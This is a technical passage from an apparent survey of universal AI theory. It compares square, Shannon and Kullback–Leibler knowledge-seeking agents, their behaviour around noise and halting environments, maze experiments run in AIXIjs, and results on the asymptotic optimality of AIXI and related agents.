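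The square utility always lies between −1 and 0, while the Shannon utility has no upper limit. De Blanc's results, which show the apparent danger of unbounded utility functions, concern computable functions, whereas the Shannon utility depends on the uncomputable $\xi$. The Shannon utility also grows very slowly as histories become less probable. A history with a probability of one in a million has a utility of about 20 bits, so it adds only about 0.00002 bits to the expected value. With $N$ possible percepts, the expected surprise of a single step is at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

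Later work often scores each step separately, using $-\xi(e\mid ha)$ or $-\log_2\xi(e\mid ha)$, and sums the scores. For the Shannon agent this changes nothing (apart from any discounting), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) points out that the per-step square utility differs from the original one over whole histories. Suppose one plan gives two percepts in a row, each like a fair coin toss, and another gives a fully predictable percept followed by one with four equally likely values. Under both plans the final history has probability 1/4, so the original square agent is indifferent between them. The per-step version scores the first plan −1 and the second −1.25, so it prefers the first, which spreads the surprise over both steps.

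### Why surprise can amount to knowledge

An improbable history is not obviously an informative one. The link comes from an assumption about the candidates. Suppose that every candidate environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts. Given the agent's actions, each candidate then allows exactly one sequence of percepts, so $\nu(h)$ is 1 if $\nu$ agrees with the history and 0 if it doesn't. The mixture becomes

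$$\xi(h)=\sum_{\nu\,:\,\nu \text{ agrees with } h} w(\nu)$$

The probability of a history is now the share of the prior weight that it has not eliminated. If $\xi(h)$ is 1/4, the history has eliminated three quarters of the prior weight, and a less probable history must eliminate more.

For example, suppose a coin is in one of 64 closed boxes, each equally likely, and the agent gets truthful answers to its questions. An answer that fits 16 boxes has probability 16/64, a square utility of −0.25 and a Shannon utility of 2 bits. If the agent finds the right box, it has collected 6 bits. It can then predict every answer, so further questions are worth nothing to it.

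The two agents can still disagree about what to ask. Question 1 is whether the coin is in the first 32 boxes. Question 2 covers only 16 boxes, but if the coin is in one of them, it reveals which one.

| | Average number of boxes left | Square value | Shannon value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 32 | −0.5 | 1 bit |
| Question 2 | 36.25 | −0.566 | 1.811 bits |

The square agent values a question at minus the average share of weight that survives the answer, so it asks question 1. The Shannon agent asks question 2 for its one in four chance of a 6-bit answer. Neither choice is a mistake, since both agents eliminate candidates and differ only in how they value a small chance of eliminating nearly all of them.

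After any history, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every surviving candidate by the same factor, $1/\xi(h)$. The Shannon utility is the logarithm of this factor, so it measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved. Leike notes that seeking entropy and seeking information about the environment are the same in deterministic environments. Orseau also proved that, in this setting and for a class of horizons, the agent's behaviour converges to optimal exploration.

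Because the agent values surprise, it behaves differently from one that values successful prediction. Ring and Orseau's third agent, which gets utility for correct predictions, prefers to ask questions whose answers it already knows. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent that aims to predict all possible futures might jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because it could then predict perfectly. The trap would have no value for an agent that seeks surprise.

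### Noise

The two levers from the first section show what happens without the assumption of determinism. The mixture gives each of L's two random bits a probability of 1/2. For R, it gives a 0 (environment A) a probability of 3/4 and a 1 (environment B) a probability of 1/4. The expected Shannon surprise from a first pull of R is

$$\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43+\tfrac14\log_2 4\approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

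and its square value is $-(\tfrac{9}{16}+\tfrac{1}{16})=-0.625$.

| | Shannon value | Square value |
|---|---|---|
| Lever L, any pull | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| Lever R, first pull | 0.811 bits | −0.625 |
| Lever R, later pulls | 0 bits | −1 |

Both agents pull L. Since L never changes the weights of A and B, they face the same comparison at the next step and pull L again. They make the same choice at every planning horizon. For the Shannon agent, $m$ pulls of L yield $m$ bits, and replacing any one of them with a pull of R lowers the total by 0.189 bits. For the square agent, $m$ pulls of L have a value of $-2^{-m}$, and the same replacement lowers it to $-1.25\cdot 2^{-m}$. Both agents therefore pull L forever and never learn which environment they are in, although a single pull of R would reveal it. The reward maximiser doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, but it tries R whenever it has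 more than three pulls.

The mixture $\xi$ combines two kinds of uncertainty. It gives a bit probability 1/2 if half its weight lies on environments that are sure to print the bit and half on environments that are sure not to, but also if every environment prints it half the time. Observing the bit rules out environments in the first case and none in the second, but the square and Shannon agents use only the probability, so they value both observations equally. Orseau acknowledged the flaw to Muehlhauser, saying that the 2011 agent works only for deterministic environments and may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Small simulated versions of both agents get stuck beside a source of random observations.

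Other fields that use surprise as a signal have the same problem. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, notes that when many outcomes are equally improbable, each has a high Shannon surprise even though nobody learns anything by seeing it. It concludes that Shannon surprise measures statistical rarity rather than a gain in knowledge.

Weak noise does less harm. If L printed a 1 with probability 0.9, it would be worth only 0.469 bits per pull, and the Shannon agent would pull R first and then go back to L for good. The square agent would do the same, since it values L at −0.82 and R at −0.625. But strong noise is easy to find. A lever that prints one of 256 symbols at random is worth 8 bits per pull, and a single experiment can match that only if it has at least 256 possible results. An experiment that takes several predictable steps to set up is even less attractive,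 because the agent gives up 8 bits at each step. In a problem from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, the agent can begin with an inspection, and a policy maximises the discounted per-step Shannon or square reward exactly when it always skips that inspection.

Moving the randomness into the list of candidates, as AIXI's own formula does, restores determinism but doesn't change the agents' behavior. For a run of $m$ pulls, we could replace A with $2^m$ deterministic environments, one for each sequence of bits that L might print, and do the same with B. Each pull of L then eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so surprise equals elimination again. But $\xi$ makes the same predictions as before, so both agents still pull L forever. They learn which random sequence L is printing, and the odds between A and B stay at 3 to 1. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on how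 the designer has divided the possibilities into environments, and the square and Shannon utilities don't depend on that division.

### Candidates that stop

Surprise can mislead the agent even when each action has at most one possible percept in each environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely environments that may stop producing percepts. After action α, the first environment returns a 0 with probability 0.1, and the second returns a 1 with probability 0.1. After action β, each returns a 0 with probability 0.5. Otherwise there is no percept. The agent can tell the environments apart only by taking α.

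Suppose the agent cares only about the next percept and uses $\xi$ as it stands, with its probabilities adding up to less than 1. The mixture gives each of the two percepts after α a probability of 0.05, and the 0 after β a probability of 0.5. The Shannon values are

$$\alpha:\; 2\cdot 0.05\cdot\log_2 20\approx 0.432,\qquad \beta:\; 0.5\cdot\log_2 2=0.5$$

The agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. A percept after α would carry 4.32 bits of surprise, but 3.32 of these come from the percept's arrival, and only 1 bit identifies the environment. A percept after β carries 1 bit, all of it from the percept's arrival. Since β produces a percept five times as often, its expected surprise is higher. As Leike and Hutter put it, the agent can mistake the entropy from the probability of finite histories for knowledge.

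The square agent would choose α here, which is worth −0.005, over β, which is worth −0.25, but for a bad reason. Its utility is negative for every percept it receives and 0 for a missing percept, so it favours actions after which percepts are likely to stop. If β produced its 0 with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, β would be worth −0.0025 and the square agent would choose it. Martin and colleagues found the same preference for death, where percepts stop, in agents with negative rewards.

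Treating the stop as a third possible outcome doesn't solve the Shannon agent's problem. Action α is then worth 0.569 bits, and β is worth a full bit because the environment stops after β with probability 1/2. On this reading the environments were never deterministic, and the agent is choosing another source of noise.

Leike and Hutter instead define the entropy seeker with Solomonoff's normalisation. Action α then offers two equally likely percepts and is worth 1 bit, while β offers one certain percept and is worth 0 bits, so the agent chooses α. This doesn't make the agent less computable, since they prove that, for a finite lifetime, some limit-computable policy comes within ε of the best achievable value. But normalisation also makes the agent ignore the risk of stopping, as it did in the perilous environment. If the missing probability represents death, the normalised Shannon agent still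 chooses α, which kills it nine times out of ten.

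## Seeking information about the environment: the Kullback–Leibler agent

The square and Shannon agents fail on noise because the mixture's probabilities combine noise with the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The weights $w(\nu)$ represent only this uncertainty, so they don't change when the agent sees a random percept to which every candidate environment gave the same probability. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined a knowledge seeker whose utility measures how much the weights change. It works with any countable list of stochastic environments and any prior, though their main interest is the list of all computable ones. They show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, and that it avoids inescapable traps.

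### Information gain

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome and averages these logarithms under the first distribution. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The information gain from a percept $e$ is the divergence of the agent's new weights from its old ones:

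$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hae)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid hae)}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

In the two-lever example, with weights of 3/4 on environment A and 1/4 on B, a 0 from lever R raises A's weight to 1, a gain of $\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.415$ bits. A 1 from R raises B's weight to 1, a gain of 2 bits. Lever L never changes the weights, so its gain is always 0.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $\nu(e\mid ha)/\xi(e\mid ha)$. Since no environment gives a percept a probability above 1, the gain cannot exceed $-\log_2\xi(e\mid ha)$, the Shannon agent's surprise. The two are equal for R, where each possible percept leaves only candidates that gave it probability 1.

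The idea is older than universal agents. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it is expected to give about an unknown quantity. From 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built curious agents that earn reward for improving their predictions, so they gain nothing from irregular noise. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) also names a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues as a forerunner. In 2011 Yi Sun, Faustino Gomez and Schmidhuber worked out how an agent can plan several steps ahead to gain information.

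### What an action is worth

Before acting, the agent has to average the gain over the percepts it might receive, using the mixture's probabilities. Leaving out the history and the action to keep the formulas short, Bayes' rule gives $w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. Substituting this both in front of the logarithm and inside it, we get

$$\sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu)\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}
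=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}
=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

The factor $\xi(e)$ cancels in the first step, and the inner sum is the divergence of the mixture's prediction from that of a single candidate environment. The expected information gain of an action is therefore the average of this divergence over the candidates, weighted by the agent's belief in each. An action has no value if all the candidates make the same prediction about its outcome, even if they all predict noise.

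Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference puts the same quantity in another form:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

Here Ent is the Shannon entropy of the predicted percept. The Shannon agent maximises the first term on the right. The KL agent subtracts the second term, which is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in. The difference is the mutual information between the percept and the environment, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* writes the KL agent's value in this form.

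As an example of the subtraction, suppose we add a lever T that prints a 1 with probability 0.2 in environment A and 0.8 in environment B. The lever gives noisy evidence about which environment the agent is in.

| First pull | Entropy of the mixture's prediction | Average noise within the candidates | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever L | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Lever T | 0.934 bits | 0.722 bits | 0.212 bits |
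| Lever R | 0.811 bits | 0 | 0.811 bits |

The Shannon agent ranks the levers by the second column and pulls L forever, while the KL agent ranks them by the last column, which gives the opposite order. One pull of R reveals which environment is real. After that, no lever has any value to the KL agent, so it is indifferent between its actions and its choice depends on how its programmer breaks ties.

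Nor does it need a long life to make the experiment worthwhile. When B had a prior of only 1/1024, the reward maximiser needed more than 1,023 pulls before trying R made sense. For the KL agent R is then worth about 0.011 bits, which is little but still more than the 0 bits it gets from L, so it includes a pull of R in its plan however short its life. (Without discounting it doesn't care when. R yields the same 0.011 bits on the first pull as on the last, and it takes some discounting, however slight, to make the agent start at once.)

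If every candidate is deterministic and never stops, the noise term is zero and the KL agent makes the same choices as the Shannon agent. In the 64-box game, it would also ask the riskier question, which has a one in four chance of revealing the coin.

The KL agent also chooses correctly in Leike and Hutter's example of environments that may stop. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept identifies the environment, so α is worth $0.1\cdot 1=0.1$ bits. After action β, both environments assign the same probability to the same percept, so β is worth nothing. Counting the stop as a third outcome makes no difference here because, for each action, the two environments are equally likely to stop. Leike and Hutter still normalise the mixture when they define the KL agent, as they do for the Shannon agent.

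### Gaining information while becoming less certain

Leike defines information gain slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights. Aslanides and colleagues use this version in their programs. The entropy reduction and the KL divergence are equal on average but can differ for individual percepts, as with lever T.

| T prints | Probability | New weight on A | KL divergence | Fall in entropy |
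|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.923 | 0.146 bits | 0.420 bits |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.429 | 0.336 bits | −0.174 bits |
| Average | | | 0.212 bits | 0.212 bits |

A 1 is evidence for B, which the agent had thought improbable. After seeing it, the agent is close to undecided, so its uncertainty has risen. Measured by the fall in entropy, which is negative here, the observation is a loss, although the agent has learned something. The KL divergence is larger for the 1 than for the 0 because the 1 changes the agent's weights more.

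Information gain can be defined as the drop in entropy of the agent's weights or as the KL divergence between the old weights and the new ones. The two have the same expected value at every step, so an agent that computes its expectations exactly makes the same choices under either definition. But if the prior has infinite entropy, the drop in entropy is infinite or undefined, while the KL divergence can still be finite.

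### A limit on what there is to learn

The Shannon agent can collect a bit from L at every pull for as long as it lives. The KL agent's total is limited, provided that its prior has finite entropy. To see why, treat all the percepts of a lifetime as a single large percept. The identity above applies to it unchanged, and since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the expected gains of the separate steps add up to the expected gain of the whole. For any history $h$, the mixture's probability $\xi(h)$ is a sum that includes the term $w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$, so it is at least as large as that term. The ratio $\nu(h)/\xi(h)$ is therefore at most $1/w(\nu)$, which gives

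$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}=\mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's uncertainty before its first action. The agent can't expect to gain more information than this in total. For the levers, the limit is 0.811 bits, and one pull of R reaches it. Pulling T repeatedly approaches the same total without exceeding it. For the coin in one of 64 equally likely boxes, the limit is 6 bits.

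A finite-entropy prior is therefore useful even when the agent can't tell at first whether something is noise. Suppose the lever L is random, but the candidates include programs that make L print the digits of π or repeat a short pattern. The agent has a reason to watch L for a while to find out whether the bits follow a rule. But its expected gains from watching have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero, and the agent won't keep choosing L forever over an experiment that keeps its value.

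### Why the universal prior needs adjusting

The universal prior, which gives environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy. A simple family of environments is enough to show it. For each length $b$, take the environments that print a string of $b$ bits ending in 1, then zeros forever, whatever the agent does. There are $2^{b-1}$ of them. A program for one of these needs the $b$ bits themselves, about $2\log_2 b$ further bits to say how long the string is, and a fixed amount of code. Its weight is therefore at least $c\cdot 2^{-b}/b^2$ for some constant $c$, and each such environment contributes at least about $b$ times this amount to the entropy. Together, the environments of length $b$ contribute roughly

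$$2^{b-1}\cdot\frac{c\,2^{-b}}{b^2}\cdot b=\frac{c}{2b}$$

The sum of $1/b$ over all lengths is infinite, and so is the entropy.

An undiscounted agent with an infinite lifetime then has the same problem as an agent with an unbounded utility function. The agent sees the string that one of these environments prints whatever policy it follows, so every policy has an infinite expected gain. With $N$ possible percepts, the expected gain from a single step is at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however large the entropy of the prior, so discounting or a finite lifetime also keeps the total finite. Leike and Hutter take the second option and leave the universal prior unchanged.

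Orseau and colleagues base their prior over all computable environments on Solomonoff's. One way to make its entropy finite is to use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$. An environment's contribution to the entropy is then, up to constants, $2^{-K}$ times $K\cdot 2^{-\varepsilon K}$. The second factor is bounded, and $2^{-K}$ sums to at most 1 over all environments, so the total is finite. This change also strengthens the bias towards simple environments. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with 1/2048 of the other's weight, compared with 1/1024 under the ordinary universal prior.

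### Noise has to be among the hypotheses

The KL agent ignores noise only if its candidate environments represent it as noise. Suppose we again split A and B into $2^m$ deterministic environments each, one for each sequence of bits that L might print in $m$ pulls. Unlike the Shannon agent, the KL agent then behaves differently. The prior's entropy grows from 0.811 bits to $m+0.811$ bits. Every pull of L now rules out half of the remaining candidates and gives one bit of information, so the KL agent pulls L for all $m$ steps.

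The agent is pursuing its goal, which is to learn which of the $2^{m+1}$ environments it inhabits, but it would disappoint a designer who wanted it to find out whether A or B was real. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes that knowledge is an objective quantity up to the choice of model class (the list of candidates) and prior, and here that choice determines what counts as knowledge. For the same reason, one can't simply put information gain into AIXI's one-line formula, whose candidates are deterministic programs.

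A list of all computable stochastic environments includes both a short program that makes every bit from L a fair coin toss and deterministic programs that happen to print the right bits. A deterministic program can match a long random sequence only by containing it, so the program is long and its weight is tiny. The coin-toss program therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and the agent learns almost nothing from further pulls of L.

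### How computable the agent is

Like AIXI, the universal KL agent is incomputable. For a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that some limit-computable policy comes within ε of the best achievable value, as they do for the Shannon agent. For an exactly optimal policy, they prove only the weaker property $\Delta^0_3$. This means that an algorithm with an oracle that determines whether any given program halts could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the optimal action.

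The gap comes from near ties. An algorithm can approximate the value of each action ever more closely, because the weights, the candidates' probabilities and the mixture can all be approximated from below, and sums, products, quotients and logarithms preserve convergence in the limit. Once the approximations are good enough, it can safely pick an action within ε of the best. But if two actions look equal so far, the algorithm can't determine whether they are exactly tied or whether one is better by an amount that will show up later. Leike and Hutter left open whether an optimal knowledge seeker could be lower in the arithmetical hierarchy than $\Delta^0_3$, and expected that it could not.

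The KL agent requires a lot of computation even with a short list of candidates. At every simulated step, the planner computes the entropy of the weights as well as updating them. Aslanides therefore gives a worst-case running time that grows with the square of the number of candidates, compared with linear growth for the reward seeker.

### Tests in small worlds

Orseau and colleagues ran several toy experiments, in which the agent behaved as they expected. AIXIjs, a program Aslanides built to run in a web browser, allows a more direct comparison because it runs small versions of the universal agents side by side. Its main world is a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, can move in four directions or stand still, and sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step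 and otherwise looks like any empty tile.

The agents plan with ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the planner samples 600 possible futures rather than working through all of them, looks six steps ahead, and concentrates on the branches that look promising. The discount factor is 0.99. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times, usually for 200 steps.

In the experiment on noise, a tile next to the starting position emits random percepts from an alphabet so large that each percept is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. The square and Shannon agents stay and watch it. The KL agent explores the maze normally, because the tile's percepts don't change the agent's weights. Aslanides designed the tile to trap the other two agents, so the experiment illustrates the theory but gives little evidence of how often such traps would occur by chance.

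The measured comparison omits the noisy tile and uses two models. In the location model, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. Every tile that isn't a wall is equally likely to hold it, so the prior's entropy is below $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits. In the Dirichlet model, named after the probability distribution it uses, the agent knows neither the maze nor where the dispenser is. It estimates separately for each tile how likely the tile is to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, and updates these estimates by counting what it sees. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over the 50 runs, of the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps.

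| | Location model | Dirichlet model |
|---|---|---|
| KL agent | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square agent | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon agent | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

Under the location model, the search ends for all three agents when the dispenser first dispenses a reward, because a single reward rules out every other location. The dispenser is then the only random thing left in the maze. It is worth 0.811 bits per step to the Shannon agent, and every other tile is worth 0, so the agent stays there. The square agent stays there too. The KL agent has nothing left to learn, so all its actions are worth 0. The program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders, sometimes onto tiles it hasn't seen. Aslanides attributes at least part of its 11-point lead to this wandering. The lead is only a little over two standard errors, given the spread between runs.

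The Dirichlet model gives a fairer picture of deliberate exploration. Finding the dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles, so the KL agent keeps exploring and has covered more than 90 per cent of the maze after 100 steps. It leads the square agent by about 12 percentage points, or more than ten standard errors. Aslanides and colleagues describe a run in which, after 440 steps, the agent was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refines its estimate for that tile.

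The difference between the square and Shannon agents under the Dirichlet model is probably due more to the planner than to the goals. ρUCT divides its value estimates by the range of possible utilities, but the Shannon utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one. The chosen limit of 1,000 bits is so large that ordinary differences of a few bits nearly disappear and no longer guide the search. The square utility has natural limits of −1 and 0. The KL agent's gain also has a natural scale, set by the entropy of its prior.

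In a still unexplained result from the same program, the square and Shannon agents collected more reward on average under the location model than the reward-seeking Bayesian agent. The maze's design gave them some help, since its only source of noise is also its only source of reward. But a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward should do at least as well as any other agent with the same prior. Aslanides gave the reward seeker's planner 2,000 samples instead of 600 and got a similar result, considered a bug implausible, and left the question open. Small differences between agents in these mazes should therefore be interpreted with some caution.

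The mazes also make exploration fairly safe. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) instead used grid worlds with random dynamics and fatal dangers to compare several intrinsic motivations, including curiosity and the pursuit of control. None was best in every environment, and their performance depended on the environment's structure and on the world model the agent had learned so far.

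## What asymptotic optimality means and why AIXI misses it

In Aslanides's mazes, the KL agent explored more in 200 steps than the other agents did. A broader question is whether an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment eventually acts as well as one that knows it. AIXI sometimes doesn't, because it can stop experimenting too early.

### Strong and weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of the standard. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$ be the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ will earn in the true environment $\mu$ from step $t$ on, divided by the discount weight that remains at step $t$. (Without this division every value would shrink to zero as the agent aged, and all policies would look equally good.) Let $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)$ be the highest value that any policy could reach from the same history. A policy is strongly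 asymptotically optimal if its shortfall vanishes,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\to\;0,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall vanishes on average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\big]\;\to\;0.$$

In both cases a single policy has to succeed in every environment of a given class.

A two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, shows the difference. One machine pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other pays 1 with probability 1/3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9.

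| Strategy | Shortfall in the long run | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Try each machine once and stay with the better one, tossing a coin after a tie | 1/3 forever, with probability 1/3 | No |
| Play the machine with the better average so far, but at random play the other one time in 100 | 1/300 at every step | No |
| Play the machine with the better average, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | At least 1/30 at each of those steps, but zero on average | Weakly |
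| Play the machine with the better average, but play the other with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ | Tends to zero | Strongly |

The agent that experiments at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making deliberate mistakes, but it makes only 20 of them in its first million plays. The agent that experiments with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ also tests both machines infinitely often, because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite. But the probability of a test at step $t$ falls to zero as $t$ grows, and so does the expected loss at that step.

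Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has produced. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a strongly optimal agent as one that will "eventually perform optimally from its position". Suppose there is also a button that breaks both machines for good. An agent that presses it earns nothing afterwards, but neither would any other policy, so the shortfall is zero and the agent counts as strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter make the same point about a "hell" state with no way out, and consider the problem unavoidable for learning agents in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

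### How AIXI stops experimenting

Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can miss the optimum even when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each a positive weight. This can happen to the two-lever agent with a discount factor below 2/3 if lever L always prints 0 instead of a random bit. The agent never tries R, so if B is the true environment, it earns 0.5 per pull forever instead of 1.

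A more patient agent would have tried R, but impatience isn't the only reason AIXI can fail. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Lattimore and Hutter summarise the 2010 result as showing that no Bayesian agent with a static prior is weakly optimal in this class. The designer fixes a static prior at the start, and it changes only through Bayes' rule. Because the result covers every such prior, it doesn't depend on the specially constructed priors that make AIXI ignore its rewards.

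The key step is to show that the agent eventually stops exploring. This can happen to an agent with two actions, Up and Down, and a discount factor of 0.9. Up always gives a reward of 1/2. Down gives 0 before some step $s$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to Down never giving a reward, 1/4 to $s=1$, 1/8 to $s=2$, and so on.

A failed try of Down loses 0.5 reward. A successful one gains 0.5 at that step and every later one, which totals 5 after discounting. A single try is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/11. The best plan is to try Down at step 2, when the chance is 3/8, rather than at step 1, when it is only 1/4. If that fails, the agent waits until step 6, when the chance is 3/16. If Down fails again, the probability that it will ever succeed drops to 1/65, and the agent chooses Up forever.

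Now suppose $s=100$. From step 100 on, the agent earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1, so its shortfall stays at 1/2. The average shortfall therefore also tends to 1/2, which means the agent isn't even weakly optimal.

The same reasoning applies, in outline, to AIXI's full list of environments. Suppose Down never gives a reward. With geometric discounting, each experiment with Down gives up at least a fixed amount of reward, so the agent tries it only if the environments in which it would be worthwhile hold at least a certain share of the weight. A failed experiment eliminates those environments. The true environment always keeps its weight, so the agent can repeat this only finitely many times. Now consider a second environment that behaves identically until the last experiment is over, after which Down always gives a reward of 1. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments,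 so it acts the same way in both and never discovers the reward.

AIXI is still rational by its own standard, which is to maximise expected reward over all the environments it considers possible. In the example, the prior probability that Down starts giving reward only after step 6 is 1/128, and the agent accepts that risk rather than give up reward on further tests. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to succeed in every environment it considers possible, however improbable.

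### Predicting the results of actions not taken

By step 100, the agent in the example predicts the rewards from Up perfectly. It expects a reward of about 0.015 from Down, but the actual reward is 1. It never receives a percept that contradicts this belief, because it no longer chooses Down.

AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that $V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ tends to zero for the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows. For another policy, the agent's estimate $V_\xi$ can stay far below the true value $V_\mu$, and the agent then has no reason to switch to that policy.

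Hutter had earlier studied a stricter standard, called self-optimisation, which requires a policy's shortfall to vanish along every possible history, not only those the policy itself produces. He proved that if any policy meets this standard in a class of environments, the Bayesian agent for that class does too. AIXI fails even the weak standard in the class of all computable environments, so no policy can be self-optimising there. An agent can therefore succeed in this class only if it chooses its own actions from the start.

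### Limits that apply to every agent

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better. They proved three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

**No deterministic policy is strongly optimal for any computable discount function.** For example, suppose Up pays 1/2 and Down pays 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Three consecutive Downs reduce the agent's value by more than 1/8, so after some step $T$ a strongly optimal agent never chooses Down three times in a row. Now suppose the environment is changed so that, after $T$, the third Down in a row and all later Downs pay 1. The agent never discovers the change because it never chooses Down three times in a row. Its value is at most 0.5, while a policy that chose only Down would get 0 twice and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.81.

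This proof doesn't cover agents that randomise their actions. Such an agent can keep trying long runs of Down with a probability that falls to zero, much like the strongly optimal strategy for the slot machines. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later constructed a randomising agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019).

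**No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.** If a program computes the agent's policy, an environment can run the same program, predict the next action, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent does something else. The agent then gets 0 at every step, although 1 is always available. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very worrying in practice, because the world is not usually adversarial and such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself. They add that the problem could become real if the environment contains another learning agent, since each could keep growing more complex to outwit the other.

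**With the discount weights $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.** As with the weights $1/t^2$, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Suppose Up gives a reward of 1/2 and Down gives 1/4, but an unbroken run of Downs from some step $t$ to step $2t$ might unlock a reward of 1. To check for this at step 1,000, the agent must choose Down until step 2,000, half its life up to then. If it checks infinitely often and there is nothing to find, its average shortfall keeps returning to at least 1/64. If it eventually stops checking, it can miss a reward that would raise its value by at least 1/8.

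Leike and Hutter report a later theorem by Lattimore that a policy can be weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments exactly when the discount function's horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition because its horizon never grows.

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter had already constructed a weakly optimal policy for deterministic environments. It follows the best policy for the first environment in a fixed list that is consistent with the history. At each step $k$, it also starts a burst of about $\log k$ random actions with probability $1/k$. Single random actions wouldn't be enough, because a reward may be reachable only through a long sequence of actions. With natural logarithms, the agent spends only about 100 of its first million steps on these bursts. Lattimore and Hutter expected AIXI to become weakly optimal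 if it explored in a similar way.

### What knowledge seekers achieve

Knowledge-seeking agents don't need this extra exploration. According to Leike and Hutter, the Shannon and KL agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, if one measures value by each agent's own utility instead of reward.

The main reason is that a deterministic environment can give the agent only a limited amount of surprise. The mixture's probability for the history never falls below the true environment's prior weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the total Shannon surprise over a lifetime is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. Suppose the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and keeps finding plans with an expected surprise of at least 0.1 bits. No outcome of such a plan can be almost certain, so every outcome carries at least some minimum surprise. If the agent carried out infinitely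 many such plans, the total would exceed $K(\mu)$ bits, so eventually no plan can offer much expected surprise.

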